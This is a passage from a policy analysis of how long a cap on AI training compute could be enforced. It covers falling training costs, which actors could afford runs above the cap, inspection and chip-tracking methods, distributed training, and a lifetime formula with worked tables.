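A cap also removes the critical period, because no law-abiding developer has the forbidden capability. The first to reach it may be a violator, and nobody will have been able to study it or use it to prepare defences. Losing that head start is a serious disadvantage if the danger is misuse of a controllable model, but it matters much less if the danger is a model that nobody can control. Such a model would be hard to use for defence, as Pilz and colleagues point out. They add that a leader who recognises the danger and holds back does not stop others from becoming able to build the same model.

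Leaders who comply with the cap would still have their chips, so they could run huge numbers of slightly weaker models in defence. A violator who can barely afford the training run may have little compute left to run its model.

### The "Meek Models" argument

Followers might catch up even without a cap, because extra compute improves a model less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a training run, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. Their models' pretraining loss follows a standard formula:

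L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, the number of FLOP multiplied by the gain from better methods. The constant 1.7 is a floor that reflects the unpredictability of text. At the start both models are 0.85 above the floor. The leader then pulls ahead, and the gap between the two models peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years the leader spends about $340 million on a run, and the gap has fallen to 0.09. After twenty years it is 0.01.

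By that point the leader would be spending over $100 trillion on one run, about as much as the world economy produces in a year. Spending cannot grow for that long, but if it levelled off, the gap would close even sooner. The exponent matters more. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap would take about ten years to peak.

The historical evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model available with the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that the cheaper models had caught up very quickly. Those prices reflect the cost of using a model. For the cost of training, they had only a rough proxy, the number of weights, and by that measure the gap was constant or growing. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning and for models trained on their own output, which may learn skills that no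 human text contains.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same MIT group, show that the conclusion depends on how one measures capability. If a measure P has an upper limit, the gap always closes in the long run:

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows, for any growth rates b > a > 1

Here b is the leader's yearly growth in effective compute, and a is the follower's. If P has no upper limit, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow. Followers catch up on the share of one-hour tasks that a model completes, because it can't exceed 100%, but the leader stays ahead on the length of task that a model can complete, which has no such limit. Both patterns appear in chess, where a cheap smartphone already beats the world champion but engines can go on improving against each other.

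The bounded measure is usually the right one for a capability ceiling, because the ceiling is a fixed level that a model either reaches or does not. Fogelson and colleagues give examples of dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability, such as guiding a novice through key steps towards a chemical or biological weapon. They conclude that restricting a rival's compute delays such a capability but does not prevent it permanently. Other harms keep growing with capability, such as attacks that can hit many targets at once, and a leader's advantage would last for those.

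Diminishing returns also make a cap harder to set. Under the loss formula, halving a model's distance from the floor takes about 90 times the compute, so an authority that wants to double that distance has to cut the permitted compute by the same factor. A modest reduction in the cap therefore makes legal models only slightly weaker.

### Years until smaller budgets are enough

Suppose training at the ceiling takes 10^26 FLOP and costs $140 million today. The table shows how long it would take for the final run to fit a smaller budget, assuming a 1.4-fold yearly gain from chips and several rates of progress in methods.

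| Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly fall in cost | Years to $10 million | Years to $1 million | Years to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.8× | 2.6 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| 3× | 4.2× | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 6× | 8.4× | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 16× | 22.4× | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The top two rows apply to a ceiling that no model has reached. The third applies to a firm that wants to match an existing model and can learn from it. The last uses the median from Scher's benchmark data, which probably overstates the gain in real ability.

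Most of the fall in cost comes from methods, so the results do not depend much on chip prices. If chip rents stayed at their current level, the price would reach $10 million after 2.4 years at the threefold rate and 1.5 years at the sixfold rate. Using November's rent and a utilisation of one third raises the starting price to $246 million and adds three to five months to the times in those two rows. The right-hand column is the least reliable, because methods that depend on scale save less on smaller runs.

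Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the starting point could be too high. If the ceiling were at the level of a model that took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, all the times in the threefold row would be about a year shorter. In backslashN's forum thread, the commenter 2001zhaozhao similarly concluded that covert projects are easier than Plan A's designers assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

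Training costs fall faster in the table than in an influential 2024 forecast. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Scharre (2024) projected that the cost of training to a given capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. Scharre assumed that better methods halve the compute needed every 8.4 months and that price-performance doubles every 2.1 years. Together these rates make training about 3.7 times cheaper each year, or about 730 times cheaper over five years. At the table's sixfold rate, a thousandfold fall takes about 3.9 years.

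Scharre's example was GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train in 2022. He projected that matching it would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. The 2024 projection was close. DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run cost about $5.6 million, outperformed the original GPT-4 at the end of that year.

The 2026 figure looks too low because rents have not fallen as Scharre assumed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so at $50 million it cost $2.4 million per 10^24 FLOP. An H100 rented in November costs almost exactly the same per operation at one-third utilisation. If methods have improved at the rate Scharre assumed, matching GPT-4 now takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP and costs about $1 million.

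### Who has budgets and clusters of this size

A well-funded AI company could easily afford a final training run at $10 million. The French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, and such a run would take less than 1% of that. Many start-ups and research institutes could afford a run at $1 million. Scharre notes that the first version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released for anyone to download, cost $600,000 to train.

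Small states have already trained large models. In 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion weights, on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre released Apertus, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That training takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the limit in the draft treaty, and would cost about $15 million at November's rental prices.

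Institutions that own their chips do not pay rent, so they are limited by how much computation their cluster can complete in a reasonable time. Better methods help an existing cluster by reducing the computation a run needs, but falling chip prices do not make the cluster any faster. The table is based on the assumptions that an institution gives its whole machine to one run for six months at a utilisation of one third, and that the run needs 10^26 FLOP today. The three supercomputers use Nvidia's GH200, which contains a chip about as fast as an H100.

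| Cluster | AI chips | FLOP in six months | Years until that is enough, at 3× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Texas at Austin, as announced in 2024 | 600 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 0 | 0 |

Public supercomputers serve hundreds of research groups, and a government is unlikely to devote one to a single training run for half a year without a strong reason. Using only a tenth of the machine would lengthen the wait by 2.1 years at the threefold rate and 1.3 years at the sixfold rate. Still, a government that made such a run a priority could do it on hardware it already has. Universities are further behind, but the larger ones could do the same in only two or three years.

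Most of the world's AI chips are also outside the best-known laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that adding the AI laboratories within Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half. Much of the rest is unavailable for training because it serves customers, but chips that serve models can generally train them too.

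### Developers and models so far

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that might have. Twelve developers had trained the 33, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had trained 19 of those. The other developers included Mistral, the American start-up Inflection, China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Huawei, and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

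Only two models on the list had estimates above 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok 3 was at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 was at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch AI labelled speculative. Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Forecasts from the same year expected rapid growth. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, gave these median forecasts for the total number of models, with their range for 2028 in brackets:

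| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (count) | about 30 | 2 |
| End of 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar figure for 10^26 FLOP, about 30 models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. It projected the size of the largest run, assumed that the sizes of other runs would be spread below it as they have been in the past, and counted how many would exceed the threshold. Its median rises to 235 models for 2030. Over the same period, the number of models released each year near the frontier, with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, grows only to 11.

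The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP now look somewhat high. Epoch AI assumed that the largest run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, but Anthropic, one of the richest developers, trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. But public counts miss unreleased models. The charts in Anthropic's disclosure include three, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

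Both forecasts hold the compute threshold fixed, but the compute needed to reach a capability ceiling falls over time. Counting the developers who already train at smaller sizes shows how many could reach the ceiling as the requirement falls. If the ceiling takes 10^26 FLOP today, better methods reduce the requirement to 10^25 FLOP after 2.1 years at the threefold rate, or 1.3 years at the sixfold rate. All 12 developers on the 2025 list had completed a run of that size.

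A thousandfold reduction, to 10^23 FLOP, takes 6.3 years at the threefold rate or 3.9 at the sixfold rate. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above that level in May 2025. If their developers had trained two or three models each, like those on the shorter list, more than a hundred developers had already trained a model above that level.

### What money does not buy

Export controls keep some actors from buying the best chips at any price. Scharre estimated that by 2027 a developer limited to older chips that comply with US rules would pay about ten times as much for a training run, if the rules stayed the same and worked perfectly. Such a developer would soon be unable to keep up with the frontier, but it would reach any given capability only two to three years late, because better methods make up for a tenfold cost penalty in that time. If better methods cut costs sixfold each year, the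 delay would be 1.3 years.

The controls have not worked perfectly. Scharre describes smuggling, rented access to chips abroad, and Nvidia's sale to Chinese firms of about 100,000 chips modified to comply with the rules, before the US government banned those chips too. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, one of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, on chips it designed itself.

Skilled staff are scarce, but a large run does not need many of them. Inflection had only about 70 employees when Microsoft hired most of them in March 2024, and by then it had trained two models with about 10^25 FLOP. Published recipes and AI models that can do much of the engineering make the task easier for newcomers. An inexperienced team should still expect failed runs, though, and one failure could use up a poorly funded actor's whole budget.

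Data is a smaller obstacle for the first stage of training than for the later ones. The Apertus team used only publicly available text, so a newcomer could obtain enough for a run of several times 10^24 FLOP. The practice tasks and expert examples for reinforcement learning are much harder to get. A firm could generate some of them with an existing model, but outsiders would find a ceiling that depends on strong reasoning in many fields harder to reach than they would expect from its cost alone.

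Power limits only the largest runs. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At a utilisation of one third, a six-month run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 19,000 H100s. Together they need about 27 megawatts, which requires a dedicated grid connection. A six-month run of 10^25 FLOP needs 2.7 megawatts, which many existing data centres can supply, and one of 10^24 FLOP needs 270 kilowatts, about as much as a large supermarket uses.

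So the obstacles other than money are also smaller for smaller training runs, with the partial exception of data for reinforcement learning. They delay newcomers by perhaps a year or two but do not stop the number of capable actors from growing.

### Able to train and likely to try

Far more organisations could have paid for a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 than the dozen that had done so. Thousands of companies can find $25 million for a project they consider important. Most had no reason to train a model, because they could rent a better one for a tiny fraction of the price. Some that did train large models later stopped competing at the frontier, as Inflection did after its staff left for Microsoft.

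A cap would weaken some of these motives and strengthen others. A company that broke the law would risk prosecution and could hardly advertise the model, so ordinary commercial developers would have little to gain. But where only relative strength matters, as in financial trading or military rivalry, a model slightly better than everyone else's can be very valuable. A cap makes a secret model above the ceiling worth more because it keeps all compliant rivals below it. The actors most likely to train one are therefore those that can benefit without selling access and do not fear the authority, especially states outside the agreement and groups under a state's protection.

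There are far fewer probable violators than capable actors, perhaps a handful even when hundreds could afford the run. The number of capable actors still matters, because each one adds a small chance of a violation. Suppose each has a 1% chance of attempting a forbidden run in a given year, independently of the others. With 12 actors, the chance of at least one attempt is 11%. With 60 it is 45%, and with 120 it is 70%. The 1% is invented, and the true figure surely differs between a listed company and a hostile intelligence service.

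A single violator could also make the ceiling ineffective by releasing the weights of a model trained above it, because other actors would no longer need to train their own. Scharre expects cheaper training to make it more likely that someone who can afford to train a model will also publish it. Open-source equivalents appeared 14 months after GPT-3 and seven months after GPT-3.5.

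## What inspectors must watch as training gets cheaper

An authority cannot know which capable actors will attempt a forbidden run, so it has to watch the chips that such a run would need. At 40% utilisation, one H100 completes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time takes about 32,000 H100s, and smaller runs need proportionally fewer.

| Size of run | H100s for 90 days | Power for the whole site | In practice |
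|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45–56 megawatts | A large data centre with its own grid connection |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5–5.6 megawatts | One hall of a data centre, or a national supercomputer |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 450–560 kilowatts | A server room with 40 eight-chip servers |
| 10^23 FLOP | 32 | 45–56 kilowatts | Four servers in one or two racks |

The lower power figures assume, as before, 1.4 kilowatts per H100, twice what the chip itself draws. The higher figures assume 2.5 times the chip's draw, based on a separate estimate by Epoch AI.

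About 80 H100s can complete 10^24 FLOP in a year, so an authority that exempts small clusters from inspection also has to consider how long those clusters could run.

### How many sites are large enough

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were in operation. Total capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold per year, and at that rate the stock would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. This figure is approximate because most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips span a factor of two, and its count omits smaller chipmakers and includes retired chips.

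Fifty million chips could fill about 1,600 clusters of 32,000, or 1.6 million clusters of 32. The real number of sites is much lower because a few companies keep most of their chips in very large data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which is no longer the largest, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, enough for 22 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

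Nobody publishes a count of AI clusters by size, but the totals limit which counts are plausible. For example, a stock of 50 million chips could be split among 300 sites averaging 120,000 chips, 1,000 averaging 10,000, 3,000 averaging 800 and 20,000 averaging 80. The 300 largest sites would then hold almost three quarters of the stock, and sites with fewer than 3,200 chips would hold 8%.

| Chips needed | Clusters the whole stock could fill | Clusters 1% of the stock could fill | Existing sites at least this large, rough estimate |
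|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 1,600 | 16 | 300 |
| 3,200 | 16,000 | 160 | 1,300 |
| 320 | 160,000 | 1,600 | 4,300 |
| 32 | 1.6 million | 16,000 | 24,000 |

Counts of ordinary data centres give a rough check. The biggest cloud and internet companies operated 1,297 large data centres in late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025), though many hold few AI chips. Figures from the insurer Allianz Trade, reported by The Asset, imply about 12,000 data centres of all kinds worldwide. These counts don't help with the bottom row, because four servers fit in a laboratory or an office basement.

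On this estimate, a thousandfold fall in the size of the run multiplies the number of sites by only about 80, from 300 to 24,000, but it changes who has to accept inspections. The 300 largest sites belong mostly to companies with compliance departments, while many of the 24,000 would belong to universities, hospitals, banks and engineering firms that have never trained a large model.

The chips are also unevenly spread among countries. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves 18% for everyone else. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes even Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal. But 18% of 50 million chips is nine million, enough for 280 clusters of 32,000 or 28,000 clusters of 320. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover most of the compute but leave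 out enough for many forbidden runs. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, because customers in other countries rent many of these systems.

### Large data centres get harder to check too

A lower cap also makes known sites harder to inspect. New Carlisle's chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four days and one of 10^24 in about an hour. Inspectors could confirm that the building exists, and even that its owner is law-abiding, and still know little about whether a forbidden run took place there.

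Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check it, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Inspectors could check an entry by re-running part of the declared work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart call building such a facility "a tall order".

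As the threshold falls, inspectors must account for a larger share of a site's computing. A site with 700,000 chips provides about 1.5 billion chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use 4.6% of them, so an inspector can rule it out by accounting for a little over 95% of the chip-hours. Ruling out a run of 10^24 FLOP means accounting for more than 99.95%. Ordinary crashes and idle time could easily exceed the remaining 0.05%.

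### Fewer outward signs and more false alarms

A 45-megawatt site needs a substation and a large cooling plant. Satellite images can show both, and the grid operator knows about the connection. Outsiders still miss a lot, even at this scale. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who track AI clusters using Epoch AI's data, treat their Chinese figures as a lower bound and leave out planned Chinese clusters because they lack information about them.

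Smaller training runs can use no more power than an ordinary business. Researchers trained BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights, in 2022 with roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The run used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. That averages 150 kilowatts, about half of what a large supermarket draws.

Power use also shows little about what the chips are computing, because climate simulations, molecular modelling and financial calculations can keep a cluster busy for weeks too. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training. Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity does better, identifying AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But researchers got that result with cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to evade it. It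 also detects training of any size, so it would flag a small, lawful run as readily as a forbidden one.

The next table shows how the workload grows under two invented assumptions: the software wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, and inspectors can make 1,000 visits a year, choosing sites at random.

| Sites to watch | Innocent sites flagged in each round | Chance of a visit during a 90-day run |
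|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 56% |
| 1,300 | 65 | 17% |
| 4,300 | 215 | 6% |
| 24,000 | 1,200 | 1% |

With 300 sites, inspectors could follow up every alarm in a week or two and still visit most sites several times a year. With 24,000, following up a single round of false alarms would take more visits than they could make in a year. An authority could hire more inspectors, and governments that took the danger seriously could afford enough of them for a few thousand sites. Getting consent may be harder, since each extra site adds another owner with trade secrets, patient records or military work to protect.

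### The chance of a year without a violation

An undetected violation occurs when someone attempts a forbidden run and inspectors miss it. If each capable actor has a 2% chance of attempting one in a given year and a 50% chance of escaping detection, each has a 1% chance per year of committing an undetected violation. If n such actors behave independently, the chance of a year without an undetected violation is 0.99^n, which is 90% for 10 actors, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000.

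The authority would have to reduce each actor's risk to about one in 9,500 to restore the 90% chance with 1,000 actors. If attempts stayed as common as before, inspectors could miss only one in 190 attempts instead of half, even though the runs would be smaller and harder to find.

The calculation treats all actors as equally likely to cheat, although most would have little reason to. If 10 actors each have a 1% risk of cheating in a given year and the other 990 each have a risk of only 0.001%, the chance that nobody cheats that year is still about 90%. If the 990 each have a risk of 0.1%, the chance drops to 34%. The result therefore depends on how likely the large majority are to cheat, and there is no data to estimate a risk of one in a thousand, let alone one in a hundred thousand.

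The assumption that actors cheat independently is also doubtful. Every violator could exploit the same flaw in a monitoring tool, and a newly published training method would tempt many actors at once. In the extreme case, where either all 1,000 actors cheat or none does, the chance of a year without violations is 99%. The expected number of violations is still ten a year, as it is under independence, but all 1,000 violations would fall in a single year instead of being spread over many. Actors also influence each other, since a prosecution would deter some, while a credible rumour that a rival had got away with cheating would push others to cheat.

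These corrections show that the 0.004% figure is too pessimistic for most plausible groups of actors. They also suggest that an authority gains more from watching a few likely violators closely than from inspecting everyone equally. To target its inspections this way, the authority needs to know who has chips.

### Tracking chips from the factory

Supporters of compute governance have a strong argument that inspectors can cope with the growing number of sites by tracking chips. However cheap a training run becomes, it still needs advanced chips, which come from very few factories. An authority could register each chip as it leaves the plant and follow it from owner to owner. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, whereas each type of equipment that nuclear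 exporters control has between 6 and 59. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make the most advanced kinds of chip.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, is optimistic for similar reasons. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. Verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. He argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

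That last argument works better for Plan A than for a fixed ceiling. A slow secret project falls behind under Plan A because the open projects keep advancing, but if a cap holds everyone below the same ceiling, it only has to reach that ceiling to catch up. The remaining 1% of today's stock is 500,000 chips, enough for about 1,600 clusters of 320 chips each.

Rapid growth in chip production helps the authority at first. If the authority registered all new chips from today and the total stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, older chips would make up 38% of the stock after one year and 6% after three. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, agrees that tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips already sold, but points out that a small untracked share can still be a large number of chips. The older chips also remain usable until they wear out, and better training methods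 keep making them more useful.

Smuggling would make the starting inventory uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's compute. Many are probably in data centres that the Chinese government could declare if it joined an agreement. Other governments would then have to judge whether the declaration was complete. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates is enough for about 40 clusters of 32,000 H100-equivalents, or 4,000 clusters of 320.

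Official trade records can help inspectors detect smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a mismatch that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. New chip producers outside the inspection system are a smaller concern for now. Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory.

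Cheaper training therefore doesn't change how many factories inspectors must watch, but it reduces how many chips the authority can safely lose track of. The tolerable loss falls from 0.05% of the stock when a forbidden run takes 32,000 chips to less than 0.001% when it takes 320. Belfield accepts that his case weakens if algorithms or distributed training improve significantly. A registry also shows only who has a chip and where, so the authority still needs a way to check what the chip computes.

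### Methods available now and later

Ansari rated 20 technical and administrative measures by how soon governments could use them. The table combines several of those ratings with an estimate of the smallest cluster each measure could plausibly cover, based on how the measure works.

| Method | Readiness | Smallest cluster covered | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Now | Any known site | Activity between visits |
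| Cloud companies' billing records | Now | A few rented chips | Chips that users own, and totals across several providers |
| Power and heat monitoring | Now, for rough detection | About 3,000 chips | What the chips compute |
| Chip registry | Near-term | One chip | Older unregistered chips, and how owners use the rest |
| Remote location checks | Near-term | One chip | What the chip computes |
| Metering built into chips | Needs research | One chip | All chips made without it |

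Site visits are the only ready-to-use method that directly covers chips regardless of their age or owner, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin them immediately. Inspectors would count the declared chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Visits need no new technology, but each additional site raises the cost.

Remote location checks would need far less labour. A server at a known place sends a coded question to a chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance, and using several servers narrows down its position. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million in total over several years. The result can be trusted only as far as the secret key that identifies each chip is protected.

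Metering would show how much computing a chip has done, which its location does not. The chip would count its own operations and stop, or report to the authority, when it reached a limit. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against a determined opponent. A secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total.

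Training would come to need far fewer chips in that time. If ceiling-scale training takes 32,000 chips today and the compute requirement falls threefold a year, it would take about 76 chips after five and a half years and 5 after eight. If the requirement falls twofold a year, it would take about 710 and 125. Metering would still be useful at those sizes because it works on single chips. But until metering was in place, the authority would have to rely on visits and records while the number of sites rose into the thousands.

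Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one design, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. In November 2024, they thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips, without waiting for owners to replace them. In April 2026, Ansari still placed such designs in the research stage.

Another of their proposals would spare small users from close monitoring. Inspectors would divide chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still run a model that answers users' questions, because text takes little bandwidth, but it couldn't efficiently join other groups in a large training run. This protection works only while a forbidden training run needs more compute than one group can supply. A group of 128 H100s can complete 4 × 10^23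 FLOP in 90 days and 1.6 × 10^24 in a year.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers normally train large models in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer before the sites combine their results, so ordinary internet connections are fast enough. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights this way, using chips on several continents. If the largest of these models was trained on a trillion tokens of text, the run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, well below any proposed cap.

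If distributed training methods work at larger scales, the size of a single cluster will no longer limit the size of a run. Ten sites with 320 chips each could do the work of one site with 3,200, minus some efficiency lost to slower communication. Scher and Thiergart expect that violators would favour this approach under a treaty, and that governments might therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Distributed training and better algorithms both reduce the size of the smallest site that inspectors must watch, and their effects multiply. If better algorithms cut the compute requirement tenfold and a violator divides the run among ten sites, each site needs only a hundredth of the original chips.

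Using more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If they have a 10% chance of discovering each of ten sites, and the discoveries are independent, they have a 65% chance of finding at least one. More sites also mean more staff who could talk, and Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protection to be effective against many kinds of violation. Dividing a run makes it safer for the violator only if the chance of discovery falls quickly enough as sites get smaller, and nobody has measured how quickly it falls.

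Barnett writes that an authority could respond by limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. He expects that capable opponents could defeat traffic monitoring and that a lower size threshold would make the system more intrusive.

If somebody trains a dangerous model, inspectors face a much larger search, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few of them. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore considers preventing the training run far easier than controlling the model afterwards. He adds that if nothing stops training from getting cheaper, a single consumer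 graphics card will eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and limits on compute would then probably be unworkable.

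## How many years a cap could be enforced

If an authority lowers the cap whenever training methods improve, it can keep AI capabilities below a fixed ceiling for as long as it can find every cluster big enough for a forbidden run. The cap stops working once violators can use untracked chips to train a model that reaches the ceiling, and lowering the legal limit further would not stop them.

### The lifetime formula

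Let D be the training compute needed to reach the ceiling today, and U the largest run that a single violator could complete on unmonitored compute. Better methods divide D by a factor of g each year, and unmonitored compute grows by a factor of h. After T years, the two quantities meet:

D / g^T = U × h^T

Solving for T gives the lifetime of the cap in years:

T = ln(D/U) / ln(g × h)

The table uses D = 10^26 FLOP and U = 10^23 FLOP, a thousandfold gap. It sets h at 1.4, which fits a violator who spends the same amount each year on chips that improve 1.4-fold a year.

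| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Where the rate comes from | Lifetime in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | Low end of the range under a cap, for a ceiling no model has reached | 10.3 |
| 2× | Lower end of the most likely range for such a ceiling | 6.7 |
| 3× | Upper end of the most likely range | 4.8 |
| 6× | Matching an existing model | 3.2 |
| 16× | Median of Scher's benchmark estimates | 2.2 |
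| 60× | Scher's weighted mean | 1.6 |

The 2024 rates that Scharre assumed for methods and chips give a similar lifetime, 5.2 years. He concluded that restricting access to compute would probably slow the spread of a capability but not halt it.

The pace of progress affects the cap's lifetime much more than the size of the gap does, because the gap enters the formula only through its logarithm. When progress is sixfold a year, a gap ten times as large adds 1.1 years. Halving the pace on a logarithmic scale, from a yearly factor of 6 to about 2.4, extends the lifetime from 3.2 years to 5.6. The authority would need a gap about 150 times as large to gain the same amount of time.

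Changing h has a moderate effect on how long the cap lasts. If the authority registered every new chip and the hidden stock stopped growing, h would be 1, and the cap would last 6.3 years at the threefold rate or 3.9 at the sixfold rate. If hidden compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as fast as the world's total stock, the cap would last 3.4 years at the threefold rate or 2.5 at the sixfold rate.

### What nobody knows about D and U

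D is the least certain input. If no model has reached the ceiling, the only way to measure how much compute that takes is to train the model that the cap forbids. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed agreements whose strict limits run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The limits differ partly because the drafters accept different amounts of risk and partly because they disagree about where the danger starts. If D could be anywhere in that range and U is 10^23, the lifetime at the threefold rate is between 1.6 and 6.4 years.

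D can also drop suddenly if AI systems reason for longer or if a new type of AI learns from far less computation. A hundredfold drop would shorten the cap's 4.8-year lifetime by 3.2 years.

The example uses a value of U that favours the authority. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster with more than 16 H100s, and 16 H100s take about six months to complete 10^23 FLOP. The example therefore assumes that inspectors find every larger cluster in the world and that nobody combines several small ones.

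Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that inspectors could do this. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as training requires smaller clusters, because the other two tasks concern chips that the authority already knows about. They think investigators can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner isn't trying to hide them. If the owner is trying to hide them, sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might go undetected.

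| Largest hidden cluster | Largest run in 90 days | Lifetime at 3× a year | Lifetime at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s | 10^23 FLOP | 4.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 320 H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 3,200 H100s | 10^25 FLOP | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 months | 7 months |
| 32,000 H100s | 10^26 FLOP | none | none |

The top row applies to a firm or university that can't hide much, and the bottom rows to a state that prepares its violation carefully. A cap could therefore hold for years against most actors but fail from the start against a few. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring has to cover either a growing amount of compute over time or a large amount from the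 start.

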